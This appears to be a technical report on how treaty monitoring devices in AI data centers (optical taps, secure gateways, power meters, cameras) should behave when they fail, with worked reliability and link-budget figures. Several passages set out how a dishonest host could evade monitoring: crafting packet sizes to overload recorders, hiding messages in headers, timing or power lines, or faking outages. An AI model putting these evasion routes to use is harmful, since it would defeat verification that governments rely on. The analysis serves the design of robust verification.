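# Fail-open and fail-closed design for treaty monitoring equipment in AI data centers

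## Monitoring equipment in AI data centers and the ways it can fail

Countries that join an international agreement on artificial intelligence would need a way to check that the others keep to it. Several research groups propose doing part of this checking with equipment inside data centers, which house the specialized chips (accelerators) used to train and run AI models. The equipment would copy network traffic, measure electric power, and film and seal the machines. Some of it will break, so its designers have to decide in advance how the data center should respond. In a fail-open design, the data center keeps running without the broken device, while in a fail-closed design, the activity that the device monitors stops.

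The host and the verifier both have a stake in that choice. The host, which technical papers call the prover, is the state and the operator whose facility contains the equipment. The verifier is the foreign state or international body that relies on the equipment. Under a treaty between the United States and China, each country would be host at home and verifier abroad. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assumes that the host is a government working with all its domestic companies and wants to break the rules undetected. It assumes that the verifier is an equally capable state that wants to steal the host's code, training data and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model). The same device has to withstand both, and a failure could benefit either.

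### What the equipment would do

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, describes six layers of checking for projects that use thousands of accelerators over several months. One layer relies on security features inside the chips, and three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviewed staff, and intelligence agencies. The other two need separate devices next to the chips: network taps, and analog sensors such as power meters.

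A network tap copies the traffic on a data link for monitoring. On optical fiber, a passive splitter can do this without electronics. In its simplest form, it is two strands of glass fused together, and it sends part of the light to its destination and part to the monitoring device. Boundary traffic passes between the data center and the outside world (engineers call it north-south traffic), while internal traffic passes between machines inside the data center (east-west traffic). Cankaya instead draws the boundary around pods of perhaps a few hundred accelerators and puts the taps on the links that carry requests and answers in and out of each pod. The links inside a pod carry far more data and tolerate delay badly, and most of that data is intermediate numbers that mean little on their own.

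That choice suits a facility that serves users, but it suits training less well because a large training run sends heavy traffic between pods. To monitor training, the verifier would need either a much larger boundary, possibly around the whole cluster, or taps on the internal links. Engineers have not yet established whether passive splitters work under realistic conditions at the speeds of those links.

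For each group of data packets, the tap computes a hash, a short string that changes if any bit of the data changes and that nobody can feasibly reverse to recover the data. Only signed hashes leave the tap, so it does not show the verifier the traffic. Each signed hash is a commitment, which fixes what data the tap observed without revealing it. The fiber that carries the commitments splits in two so that the host and the verifier receive the same ones, and each party records when they arrive. The host keeps its own copy of the traffic and recomputes the commitments from it to make sure that the tap sends out nothing else. At any later time, the verifier can pick commitments at random and demand the data behind them. The host then feeds that data into an isolated group of computers inside its own facility. There, machines that each side trusts compare the data with the hashes, rerun the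 computation that the host claims to have done, and release only a verdict.

The record therefore requires both the commitments from the tap and the data stored by the host. If a tap fails, the host may still have a complete copy of that hour's traffic, but the verifier cannot confirm that it is genuine without the commitments. If a disk at the host fails, the commitments survive but the data are lost. Cankaya counts any data that the host cannot produce as a failed challenge, whatever the reason. This is harsh on a host whose disk has broken, but a more lenient rule would let a host conceal files by deliberately losing them.

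Power meters give a coarser check. Accelerators draw more electricity when they work harder, so the verifier can use the readings to estimate how much computing a facility did, then compare that with the workloads the host declared. If the declared workloads account for only, say, 70% of the estimate, the host has to explain the other 30%, which the verifier cannot identify from the meter readings.

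Cameras, seals and guards protect the rest of the equipment. Cankaya wants continuous monitoring of who enters the building, which devices they touch, the cabling of the taps and sensors, and the outer perimeter. Seals have only a supporting role in the draft, and Cankaya doubts that anyone will soon make hardware fully tamper-proof against a rival state. If a camera stops working, it interrupts what nuclear inspectors call continuity of knowledge, an unbroken and trustworthy record of what happened to a monitored item, even if every tap in the building still works.

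Silence reveals a failure in only some of these devices. A tap sends commitments continuously, so the verifier would notice if they stopped. Cankaya also proposes sensors that pick up suspicious radio or sound emissions from the servers. These send the verifier an alarm when they detect a violation and otherwise send nothing. This restriction protects the host's secrets, but it also means the verifier can't distinguish a broken sensor from a working one that has detected no violation. The usual engineering remedy is a heartbeat, a regular test message whose absence shows that a device has stopped working.

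### Treaties and prototypes in late 2026

As of late November 2026, no known treaty requires a host to accept any of this equipment, and most of it exists only on paper or in small pilots. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that many of the technologies they describe "have yet to be built or stress-tested", and they expected that determined states could get around the taps and sensors until research had advanced much further.

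Engineers have since started building some monitoring equipment. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two projects in their builders' own words. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is making a pilot system that puts network taps on one rack of Nvidia H200 accelerators and recomputes workloads to check them. Lucid Computing, a startup, operates a testbed of racks with H100 servers, on which a government-funded team of attackers tries to defeat the monitoring. The attackers control the test plan and publish their findings, including negative results. A rack holds a few dozen accelerators, so both projects are far below the scale that Baker and colleagues have in mind. Amodo's account doesn't report how often the devices break down.

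The United States and China, the two most likely parties to a treaty, have made diplomatic progress on AI, but not on monitoring equipment. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (the Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence"), which the White House said would meet by November, as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). They also planned a channel for warning each other of dangerous AI incidents. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought the channel might come about, but did not expect the two powers to discuss comprehensive AI governance. On November 10, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on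 AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Back in Washington, Trump announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he did not say what the guardrails would look like or when they would be negotiated. Bessent said the same day that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military operation, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

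VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes that understanding, and quotes Trump's opposition to "any form of globalist regulation". The presidents are due to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the understanding. Neither government has published any provision for foreign devices in data centers, so evidence on how such devices would fail has to come from designs, small pilots and older fields with similar problems.

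### Running and recording are separate questions

When a monitoring device fails, it helps to consider separately whether the facility keeps running and whether a trustworthy record continues, because any combination of the two can occur. The terms "fail-open" and "fail-closed" describe only whether the facility keeps running.

| Facility | Trustworthy record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps running | Continues | One of two taps on a link fails, and the other goes on hashing the same traffic. |
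| Keeps running | Stops | The hashing board behind a passive splitter fails. Traffic flows on through the glass, but no commitments leave. |
| Stops | Continues | A tap fails, and a safety switch cuts the power to its pod. A meter with its own battery logs the drop to zero. |
| Stops | Stops | A power cut takes down the accelerators, taps and meters together. |

People who worry about fail-open designs usually have the hashing board in mind. Its failure produces a monitoring gap, a period in which the facility could operate and no device made a trustworthy record. A power cut can also produce a gap, because a verifier abroad who receives nothing from a site cannot tell whether the building is dark or the host has restarted the accelerators on diesel generators and left the monitoring equipment off. Even if the host truthfully says that everything stopped, the gap remains unless a surviving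 device recorded the stop. A fail-closed design therefore gives the verifier much less assurance than it seems to if nothing confirms that the machines stopped.

A fail-closed requirement must also specify what stops, since a device can stop only the activity that passes through it. A gateway, for example, carries all traffic across a facility's boundary. If it fails closed, outside users lose service at once, but the accelerators behind it still have power and can continue training a model on data that the host loaded earlier. If an agreement describes a gateway as "fail-closed" without specifying what stops, the verifier could believe that the whole facility has stopped when only service to outside users has. Fail-open designs are also common. A bypass tap, for example, is designed to keep a link open by routing traffic around an inline device that stops responding.

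A fail-safe device is designed to fail into the least harmful state, which depends on the harm its designers feared. Locksmiths call an electric lock fail-safe if it releases when the power goes out, so that people can escape a fire, and fail-secure if it stays locked. A fail-safe railway signal turns red and stops the trains. In a monitored data center, the host would consider it safe to keep running and the verifier would consider it safe to stop, so a treaty that asked for "fail-safe" equipment would not settle which should happen when the equipment failed.

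The term "fail-secure" is also unclear about whose security it means, though it sounds closer to "fail-closed". In Cankaya's design, if the two sides' computers disagree during a check, no result leaves the isolated environment. This rule is fail-secure for the host because its secrets stay inside. The disagreement triggers an investigation, during which the data center keeps operating as before.

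"Open" and "closed" have opposite meanings in different trades. To a plumber, a cooling valve that fails open keeps water flowing when the control signal is lost, and network engineers use the term the same way for traffic. To an electrician, a relay has failed open when its contacts have parted and the power is off. All three trades work in the same data center, so if each took a treaty clause requiring every device to "fail open" literally, the network would stay up and the electricity would be cut. Here fail-open always means that the facility keeps running, so a power relay whose contacts part on failure is fail-closed.

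### Three awkward failures

Clean breakdowns fit the definitions easily. Devices that half work are harder to place.

Suppose a tap keeps sending commitments and its heartbeat arrives on time, but the commitments are an hour old. The tap has failed open, because the facility keeps running without a trustworthy record of the present hour. The monitoring gap began when the data went stale, even if nobody noticed until later.

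How soon anyone notices such a failure depends on the design. Cankaya's taps send no timestamps, because a malicious tap could hide stolen information in their final digits, so both parties use the time of arrival. If a tap repeats old commitments, the verifier can find the duplicates among those it has stored, since live traffic should almost never produce the same hash twice. A tap working through a backlog is harder to detect, because each commitment is new and genuine but late. The host recomputes every hash from its own copy, so it would see the delay before the verifier did, but a dishonest host would have no reason to report it. Whether the late record can still be trusted depends on whether anyone could have changed the waiting data before the tap hashed it.

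A tap can also fail by slowing traffic down. A passive splitter adds no meaningful delay, but some proposed devices sit in the line and rewrite what passes through. Cankaya's design includes active wardens, which smooth out packet timing and clean up headers to prevent hidden messages. The draft leaves them off the internal links because the delay would hurt performance there. If a faulty warden lets through only a tenth of the normal traffic, the verifier may still have a complete record and no grounds for complaint, while the host effectively has an outage.

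Asking only whether the facility is running would miss a partial slowdown, so a numerical threshold is a sensible fix. For example, the parties could agree that a link running below half its normal capacity counts as stopped. Without a threshold, a verifier that controlled the device could throttle a rival's data center and claim that nothing had failed.

In the last case, a tap records accurately but cannot reach the verifier, perhaps because an excavator has cut a cable. The facility keeps running and the tap keeps making commitments. A monitoring gap depends on what the device recorded, not on what the verifier received, so the failure may only cause a delay. Until the link is restored, however, a verifier abroad cannot tell whether the cable has been cut or the tap has stopped working.

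The answer then depends on whether the commitments were stored where the host could reach them, since the host might have deleted some. Cankaya suggests a partial defence, in which the tap signs a running summary of all its commitments so far (the roots of a structure called a Merkle mountain range), so that a later summary would expose any missing entry. The summary would prove the order of events but not their timing, because in this design the verifier infers when each commitment was made from when it arrives, and the whole backlog arrives at once.

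### Why the choice is hard

The conflict between fail-open and fail-closed comes from two premises that are both difficult to deny:

- Stopping a facility is costly.
- A host can exploit a period in which its facility runs unobserved.

When a data center stops, expensive hardware sits idle, users lose service, and part of a training run may be lost. Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept monitoring only if it costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Those figures are for the equipment, and outages would add to the cost. If faults idled a facility for 10% of its working life, the value of the wasted hardware would equal the upper limit for the entire monitoring system.

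Letting a data center run unobserved is dangerous because it weakens deterrence. In the same draft, Cankaya assumes a host that will cheat only if it expects to stay hidden. Such a host holds back as long as *p* × *C* > *G*, where *p* is the chance of detection, *C* the cost of exposure and *G* the gain from cheating. During a monitoring gap *p* falls, though not necessarily to zero, since other devices and human sources may still be at work. If *C* and *G* stay the same, a violation that was not worth the risk before the gap can become worth it during the gap. A technical fault also does not show whether it was deliberate or accidental, so the host can claim it was an accident.

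The verifier therefore bears the risk when a device fails open, while the host bears the cost of the shutdown when it fails closed. A fail-closed design also gives whoever controls the device a way to shut the facility down. Baker and colleagues urge caution with any monitoring mechanism that can also be used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve its use. A fail-closed device is such a mechanism, and when it breaks it stops the data center without anyone's approval.

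How much device failures matter in practice depends on how often they happen, and nobody has run treaty equipment for long enough to know. To illustrate the arithmetic, this report uses a hypothetical facility with 100,000 accelerators and 1,000 monitoring devices. Each device fails once in 100,000 hours on average, and each repair takes 24 hours. All four figures are assumptions. The number of devices is at least plausible, because the facility would need about 1,000 if each pod of 300 accelerators had one tap, one power meter and one camera.

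A single device in this facility is very reliable. It runs for more than eleven years between failures and works 99.976% of the time. A thousand of them together give a different picture:

1,000 devices ÷ 100,000 hours = 0.01 failures per hour, or one failure every 100 hours

0.01 failures per hour × 8,760 hours in a year = 87.6, or about 88 failures a year

Under these assumptions, a monitoring device somewhere in the building breaks about every four days, even if nobody does anything wrong. Devices ten times as reliable would still fail about nine times a year in total, and devices half as reliable about 175 times.

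The calculation assumes that failures are independent and equally likely at any time. Real equipment tends to fail more often when it is new and again when it is old. It also suffers common-cause failures, in which one event, such as a power cut, disables several supposedly independent devices. Cankaya still lists the taps' power supply as an open question. The figure of 88 also excludes undetected failures, so a tap that sends stale commitments is counted only once somebody finds it.

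## Network taps that can be bypassed and gateways that cannot

When a monitoring device breaks, the effect on traffic depends mostly on where the device sits. A device beside the link works from a copy of the traffic, so the original still arrives if the device fails. A device in the link has to receive each packet and send it on, so its failure stops traffic unless there is a way around it. The table shows how three designs behave without further safeguards.

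| Design | Power loss | Crash | Overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive splitter with a recorder behind it | Traffic continues and the record stops. | Traffic continues and the record stops. | Traffic continues and the record has holes. |
| Inline device with a bypass tap | Traffic pauses briefly, then continues unrecorded. | Traffic pauses until the bypass tap reacts, then continues unrecorded. | Traffic slows or loses packets, and may switch to the unrecorded path. |
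| Gateway without a bypass | Boundary traffic and the record both stop. | The result depends on which part crashes. | Boundary traffic slows or loses packets. |

### Passive splitters

A passive splitter divides light without power or software, so a power outage or software crash cannot disable it. The manufacturer melts two optical fibers together and stretches the joint until light leaks from one core into the other. The dimensions of the joint determine how much light crosses over. A 90/10 splitter, for example, sends 90% of the light to its destination and 10% to the recorder, the board that hashes the copied traffic.

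If the recorder loses power or crashes, the other 90% of the light still reaches its destination.

A monitor that only receives a copy of network traffic is inherently fail-open because it cannot stop the traffic. Network security engineers usually credit this point to a 1998 paper by Thomas Ptacek and Timothy Newsham on evading intrusion detection systems, which watch networks for attacks. Traffic has to pass through a firewall, however, so a firewall that stops working can block the link.

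The splitter does weaken the signal permanently. Engineers measure the loss in decibels (dB), a logarithmic unit that lets them add up the losses along a link. A component that passes a fraction *f* of the light costs −10 log₁₀(*f*) dB, so passing 90% costs 0.46 dB and passing half costs 3 dB. Each type of link has a budget, which is the largest total loss it is designed to tolerate. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, gives a budget of 2.7 dB for DR4, a common 400-gigabit link, or slightly more if its connectors reflect very little light. Suppose a DR4 link runs for 100 meters and has four connectors:

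- Fiber: 0.1 km × 0.4 dB per km = 0.04 dB
- Connectors: 4 × 0.35 dB = 1.40 dB
- 90/10 splitter: 0.46 dB for the diverted light, up to 0.20 dB for imperfections and 0.10 dB for two splices = 0.76 dB
- Total: 2.20 dB, which leaves 0.5 dB of the budget

Cankaya treats a margin below 0.5 dB as unworkable and one below 1.5 dB as marginal, so the example link only just passes. Running the cable without patch panels would remove two connectors and reduce the loss by 0.7 dB. A splitter that diverts more light would exceed the loss budget. Siemon, a cabling manufacturer, lists a maximum loss of 2.1 dB on the live side of a 70/30 splitter, which would put the link 0.84 dB over.

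Splitters for 400-gigabit links are already on the market. In *Monitoring 400Gb/s transceivers using EDGE™ TAP modules*, Crook and Carpenter describe Corning's products for two such links and stress that engineers must include the tap in the link budget. Cankaya's calculations support 90/10 and 95/5 splitters on single-mode fiber, which usually connects pods to each other. The cheaper multimode fiber inside many pods supports only a 95/5 splitter, and only with direct cabling. Google's newest pods are even harder to tap because their links send light both ways along one fiber and already lose much of it in other components.

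Even a splitter that fits within the link's optical loss budget can make the link less reliable. Cankaya cites measurements from Meta's data centers in which some optical links received far less light than most, and concludes that an extra 0.5 dB of loss would measurably increase failures across a large fleet. A passive splitter keeps the link working when the recorder breaks, but it leaves less margin for dirty connectors and aging lasers.

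The recorder gets very little light. With typical transmitters, a 90/10 splitter delivers between −10 and −7 dBm (decibels relative to one milliwatt) to it. The best ordinary receiver that Cankaya found for this speed needs −9.7 dBm, so the margin is between −0.3 and +2.7 dB. As a laser dims with age, the copy could become unreadable while the live link still works. More sensitive detectors already in mass production would help. At the doubled signaling rate of 1.6-terabit links, the best ordinary receiver needs −4.8 dBm, so the recorder would fall short by 2.2 to 5.2 dB without amplification or a better detector.

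A DR4 link also spreads its data across four fibers in each direction, so it needs eight splitters. If a recorder loses the signal from one fiber, it can no longer reassemble the packets. Cankaya lists this spreading of data and the need for amplification among the unresolved questions about optical splitters.

### When the recorder cannot keep up

An overloaded recorder is harder to notice than a dead one. The splitter keeps delivering a copy at full speed, and the recorder loses whatever it can't process. In *Network Traffic Hashing*, Amodo Design measured this by sending test traffic over a 400-gigabit link to a server with a 32-core processor, which hashed the contents of each packet. With 1,500-byte packets, two of the three families of hash function tested kept up once they had enough processing threads. With packets of 512 bytes or less, none kept up, and the server lost packets.

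Small packets are difficult because each one needs its own handling, and a 400-gigabit link can carry about 595 million of the smallest packets per second. Running more program threads than physical cores made the losses worse at small packet sizes, because threads shared cores and their queues overflowed. Amodo Design also tried a specialized network processor from Nvidia, whose hardware-accelerated hashing leveled off at about 162 gigabits per second regardless of packet size.

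The test traffic used many addresses so that the network card would distribute packets among the cores. If every packet had carried the same address, one core would have received them all. A host controls the size and addressing of its own traffic, so if a recorder can record only certain packet sizes and address patterns reliably, the host can create a monitoring gap by sending others.

Reconfigurable chips called FPGAs could hash the traffic in dedicated circuits. Cankaya estimates that twelve hashing circuits, occupying about an eighth of a mid-range chip, could handle 400 gigabits per second. The estimate also depends on packet size, because the proposed hash function, SHA-3, works in blocks of 136 bytes, and a 64-byte packet hashed on its own takes up a whole block. Twelve circuits would hash about 375 million such packets per second, but a 400-gigabit link can carry 595 million. The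 designer would need to add circuits to handle the smallest packets, and the chip has room for them.

Hashing packets in groups reduces that work, but losing one packet then spoils the hash for its whole group. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets and the recorder loses 1% of packets at random. Only about 22% of groups (0.99¹⁵⁰) would be complete. The other 78% of the hashes would not match the host's copy, even though the host had kept every packet. Real overload tends to lose packets in bursts, which would spoil fewer groups for the same loss rate. The recorder should report how many packets it lost, or the verifier may mistake a fault in its own equipment for missing or altered data.

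For links to storage, Cankaya proposes saving money by building recorders that can't handle peak traffic. The storage links of a 256-accelerator unit could together carry 25.6 terabits per second, but the recorders would handle only about 3, since the links are idle most of the time. The host would have to promise not to fill all the links at once, and the taps could check whether it kept that promise.

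The links between pods carry too much traffic to record in full. Cankaya would put splitters on all of them and use an optical switch to connect the recorder to one link at a time, chosen at random from 256. If that switch got stuck, the recorder would keep producing valid commitments, but only for one link, so the verifier would need to check which links the commitments came from.

### Inline devices and bypass taps

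Splitters work only on optical fiber, but accelerators within a rack often communicate over copper. A copper tap must read the electrical signal and retransmit it. Niagara Networks, a manufacturer, notes that copper taps always need power and that its own models contain "fail-safe circuitry" to keep traffic flowing when the power fails.

Even that is difficult at the speeds of the newest AI racks. Cankaya considers inserting a signal repeater into the copper link and copying the traffic from there. Each repeater would add roughly 60 nanoseconds of delay. If the repeater lost power, the link would go down unless another circuit could carry the signal around it at full speed. The alternative is to modify the switch chips so that they copy traffic internally. This would add no delay to the live traffic, but only the chips' manufacturers could make the change.

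On slower links, engineers usually put a bypass tap around the inline device. The bypass tap has two ports for the link and two for the device. In normal operation, traffic enters the bypass tap, travels through the device and returns before continuing along the link. The bypass tap uses a heartbeat to check that the device still forwards packets:

1. The bypass tap sends a small test packet into the inline device.
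2. The device forwards the packet like any other, and it returns at the bypass tap's other device port. The bypass tap removes it so that it never enters the live link.
3. The bypass tap repeats this at a fixed interval and sets its count of missed beats to zero whenever a test packet returns.
4. If a test packet has not returned when the next is due, the bypass tap adds one to the count.
5. When the count reaches a set limit, the bypass tap connects its two link ports directly, and traffic no longer passes through the device.
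6. The bypass tap keeps sending test packets to the device. Once they return reliably, it routes traffic through the device again, either automatically or after an operator approves.

The interruption lasts about

*T* = *n* × *i* + *s*

where *n* is the number of missed beats allowed, *i* the interval between them and *s* the switching time. With three beats, an interval of 100 milliseconds and a switching time of 10 milliseconds, *T* is 310 milliseconds. If the device fails just after it has forwarded a test packet, one more interval passes before the first miss, so the worst case is 410 milliseconds. A complete loss of power can trigger the switch sooner, because the signal on the device ports disappears.

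Triggering the bypass after one missed test packet would shorten the interruption to between 110 and 210 milliseconds, but it would also cause false alarms. If chance errors destroy one test packet in 10,000 and the device sends ten per second, the bypass would trigger about 86 times a day. Requiring three misses in a row would reduce that to about once in 3,000 years if the losses were independent. They often aren't, since a congested device delays several test packets in a row. An overloaded device can therefore be bypassed even though nothing in it is broken, and the monitoring gap then begins when traffic is heaviest.

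The heartbeat tests only whether the device forwards packets, which is what a network operator cares about. If the hashing program crashes while the forwarding circuits keep working, the test packets still return on time, and the bypass tap keeps sending traffic through a device that no longer records it. A treaty version could have the device hash the test packets too, so the verifier could check for those hashes in the record.

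A device can also fail open through software if its operator configures it to forward packets without hashing them when the hashing program stops. This method is fast and needs no extra parts, but it works only while the device has power and a working processor. A hardware bypass uses a relay, or a small optical switch on fiber links. Electric power holds it in the position that sends traffic through the device, and when the power goes out, the relay or switch returns to the direct path. Both mechanisms can fail if the device freezes while it still has power, so the bypass tap also needs a heartbeat or a watchdog timer.

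Inspectors can examine a relay and test it by cutting the power. A software setting is easier to change, and someone could change it after the inspection without any visible sign, so the verifier would need a trustworthy report of the current configuration.

Some bypass taps also offer a reverse mode, which cuts the link when the device fails. The equipment at each end then behaves as if someone had unplugged the cable. Network operators choose this mode when they would rather lose a connection than leave it unprotected, or when a second connection can take over. One setting therefore determines whether such a tap fails open or closed, and a treaty would have to specify that setting and who may change it.

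Data center networks reroute traffic automatically when a link goes down. If the backup route has no tap, cutting the monitored link moves the traffic onto an unmonitored one, so the facility as a whole fails open even though the link fails closed. Cankaya requires all traffic in and out of the accelerators' servers to pass through at least one tap, and that requirement has to cover backup routes too.

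### The secure gateway

A bypass makes most sense for a device that only records. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway that also changes the traffic. It sits between the outside world and the accelerators, at a point where the host has usually removed the internet encryption.

Each packet has a header with addresses and other delivery information. Senders can choose some header fields freely, and a dishonest host could use them to send hidden messages. For example, it could set the port number to 5000 to signal a zero and 5001 to signal a one. The gateway overwrites such fields with random numbers and keeps a table of the changes so that replies still reach the right recipient.

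Neither side may pick the random numbers alone, because it could also hide messages in them. A device from each side therefore commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two. The devices prepare these numbers in bulk, and the gateway uses them in order.

The intervals between packets can also carry a message, so the gateway holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule. Like the taps, it hashes the packets' contents and sends only the hashes to the verifier. Both sides check the gateway's output through passive splitters.

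The paper and its six appendices do not specify what the gateway should do when it loses power, crashes or receives too much traffic. They discuss failures only in the host's own cluster, where a dishonest host could fake breakdowns to send small amounts of hidden information. However, the gateway's physical design determines what happens when it loses power. The gateway transmits each packet anew, so without power, boundary traffic and its recording both stop, although the accelerators can keep working.

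The effect of a partial crash depends on which part of the gateway fails. If the part that rewrites headers freezes, traffic stops. If only the hashing part fails, traffic might continue without a record, unless the builder makes forwarding depend on hashing. The hashes also pass through a host-controlled component that evens out their timing so that the verifier's hardware cannot leak secrets. If that component fails, the hashes stop arriving even though the gateway is working. The verifier's equipment can observe the component's output through a splitter and could show where the hashes disappeared, but a treaty would still have to specify whether traffic should stop.

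Adding a bypass would keep the link open in all these cases, but it would weaken monitoring more than bypassing a recorder would. During the bypass, a second recorder behind a passive splitter could still hash packet contents for the verifier to check later, but it couldn't rewrite headers. The gateway's hashes do not cover headers, and storing the headers as well would help little. Legitimate software picks many header fields at random, and an encrypted message also looks random, so nobody could tell from the record whether the host had sent one. Any check of the record would also come after the message had left the building.

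Even a working gateway gives incomplete protection. Cankaya and colleagues consider hidden messages in AI model outputs a far larger channel than those that remain in headers and timing. To limit that channel, the verifier must rerun the declared computations and compare the results with the hashes. If a bypass stops the hashing as well as the rewriting, the verifier loses both defenses, and the host can send data openly.

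A bypass would also interrupt service. The computers at each end of a connection use different port and sequence numbers, and the gateway translates between them. Once a bypass removes the gateway, replies arrive with numbers the recipient does not expect, and existing connections break. Users can reconnect over the direct path, but those connections break when the gateway returns because they are missing from its connection table. A crash that erases the table would break connections in the same way.

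When an inline gateway that forwards only what it has rewritten and hashed is overloaded, excess packets wait in its buffer and are then dropped. Most senders respond by slowing down and resending them. The record stays complete, but the host loses capacity. An overloaded passive recorder loses part of the record while traffic continues at full speed. Cankaya and colleagues tested the rewriting only in a software simulation that ran at about 39 megabits per second, but they cite a research prototype that handled 100 gigabits per second and 200,000 simultaneous connections.

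The gateway can also fail by running out of random numbers, which it needs to rewrite new connections safely. If either side's device stops contributing them, a stock of one million would last about 17 minutes at 1,000 new connections per second, with each connection using one number. The gateway would then have to refuse new connections or let them through with their original headers. Refusing them would let the verifier cut off service by switching off its own device, while letting them through would let the host remove the protection the same way.

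The cost of an outage depends partly on how many accelerators share a gateway. Cankaya estimates that a unit of 256 accelerators can earn about $100,000 a day from serving users, and expects gateways with redundant parts to be at least as reliable as the networks around them. The hypothetical facility with 100,000 accelerators would need about 390 gateways if each unit had its own. If each gateway failed once per 100,000 hours and took 24 hours to repair, about 34 units a year would lose a day's service, costing $3.4 million in total. A single gateway for the whole facility would fail about once every eleven years, but each failure would cost about $39 million. The average annual cost is the same, but a single gateway allows one fault, or one person able to cause it, to disconnect the entire facility.

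## Meters, cameras and watchdog timers with their own power

A camera on the wall can fail without stopping the accelerators because nothing the facility needs passes through it. A gateway, by contrast, carries users' traffic and can disconnect them when it breaks. Like the camera, a power meter that clamps around a cable can fail without affecting the host, although the verifier loses evidence. The meter measures current from the strength of the magnetic field it creates around the cable, so it never touches the metal that carries the current. A meter wired into the circuit can cut the power if it burns out.

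These devices are fail-open by construction, but people can undo that by making other systems depend on them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, sometimes shares monitoring equipment with the operators of nuclear plants. Its guidance for host countries (IAEA, 2014) lists lower costs among the benefits of sharing. If an AI data center shared power meters in this way, and its control software used the readings to prevent overloads, the software might shut down racks when a meter stopped reporting. Separate meters for the host and the verifier would avoid this problem.

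A clamp-on meter can also fail while still sending readings. Its ring opens so that an installer can fit it around a cable, and if the ring isn't fully closed, the readings are too low. The verifier would receive regular, plausible figures that made the facility seem less busy than it was. One check is to compare the total of all the pods' readings with the reading from a meter on the building's main supply.

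### Outlasting a power cut

A monitor that runs on the host's electricity stops when that supply stops or when someone switches off only the monitor's circuit, which can happen by accident. The IAEA notes that some nuclear operators label the inspectors' cables and sockets in English and the local language so that maintenance staff do not unplug them by mistake.

A battery keeps the monitor running through a power cut and lets it record when the cut began and ended. Suppose a meter on a pod's supply cable loses external power at 2 a.m. If the pod's current drops to zero at the same moment, the power probably failed in the whole area. If the pod's current stays normal, only the monitoring circuit lost power, and the verifier has reason to ask why. A meter without a battery would have stopped recording at 2 a.m. in both cases.

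The battery lasts for

*t* = *E* ÷ *P*

where *E* is the energy it stores and *P* is the average power the device draws. For illustration, a 100 watt-hour battery, about the size of a large laptop's, would run a 0.5-watt meter for 200 hours, or about eight days. It would run a 60-watt traffic recorder for one hour and forty minutes.

Like the meter, most nuclear monitoring equipment can run on its own power. The IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011) describes a system of up to six cameras that runs for about 48 hours without outside power, and a portable camera that runs for up to 100 days. A mobile neutron detector collects data for more than eight weeks on its battery. An electronic seal, which checks a loop of optical fiber with a pulse of light about eight times a second, runs for two years on two AA lithium cells.

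Cameras save energy by taking still pictures instead of filming. According to Fournier's *Surveying safeguarded material 24/7* (2016), the IAEA's cameras take one picture every second in busy places and one every ten minutes or more in quiet ones. A traffic recorder can't do this because it has to hash every packet. Running a 60-watt recorder for 48 hours takes about 2.9 kilowatt-hours. If a third of the 1,000 devices in the hypothetical facility were taps with such recorders, they would need almost one megawatt-hour of batteries. That is a lot of batteries to install and inspect, although 100,000 accelerators drawing a kilowatt each would use the same energy in about 35 seconds.

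Nobody has settled how to power the taps. Cankaya asks how to securely power both them and the isolated computers that rerun the host's work. Security matters because a device can send a signal along its power cable by varying how much electricity it draws. Cankaya ranks power lines with radio as the hidden channels that could carry the most data. Filters can block such signals, but manufacturers make the best ones in small numbers and largely by hand. The isolated computers need especially good filters because they handle model weights and customer data, and a leak of even a few bits could matter.

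A host that supplies a tap's electricity can also cut it off. The verifier could avoid the need for a power cable by bringing in batteries, but a 60-watt recorder would use 1.4 kilowatt-hours a day, so someone would have to replace them constantly. The tap could instead share a supply cable with the pod it monitors, so that nobody could switch off the tap without switching off the accelerators. This would work only if nobody rewired the pod, and it would not help if the tap's own power converter failed. A battery that charges from the shared cable would cover short interruptions, but the cable would still need a filter.

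### Sensing, storage and the link to the verifier

A monitor with power can still fail to produce evidence. It has to sense something, store the result and send it to the verifier, and any of these steps can fail while the other two work.

| What fails | Example | What the verifier receives | Can the record be recovered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | A trolley blocks the camera's view. | Pictures of the trolley | No |
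| Storage | The memory card wears out. | Live pictures, as long as the link works | Only the pictures already sent |
| Link | An excavator cuts the cable. | Nothing | Yes, if the camera stored its pictures |

Sensing failures are easy to overlook because the equipment itself still works. A camera with a full battery still needs the facility's lights to see. The IAEA handbook acknowledges that loss of light eventually makes surveillance inconclusive, and the agency developed a battery-powered lamp as a backup. The agency's software also scans incoming pictures for black ones. In a data center, however, a black picture could be normal, because operators may turn off the lights in halls where nobody is working. The parties could require constant lighting or use infrared cameras, but an infrared lamp powered by the camera's battery would reduce how long the battery lasts.

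Objects that block a camera's view cause similar trouble. In one case from the IAEA's guidance, workers brought a large tool box into an area that held nuclear material. The box blocked part of a camera's view and was big enough to hide the material, so inspectors had to re-establish what was there. The operator switched to smaller tool boxes. Server racks arrive and leave on trolleys, so a data center would need similar rules about where people may park the trolleys.

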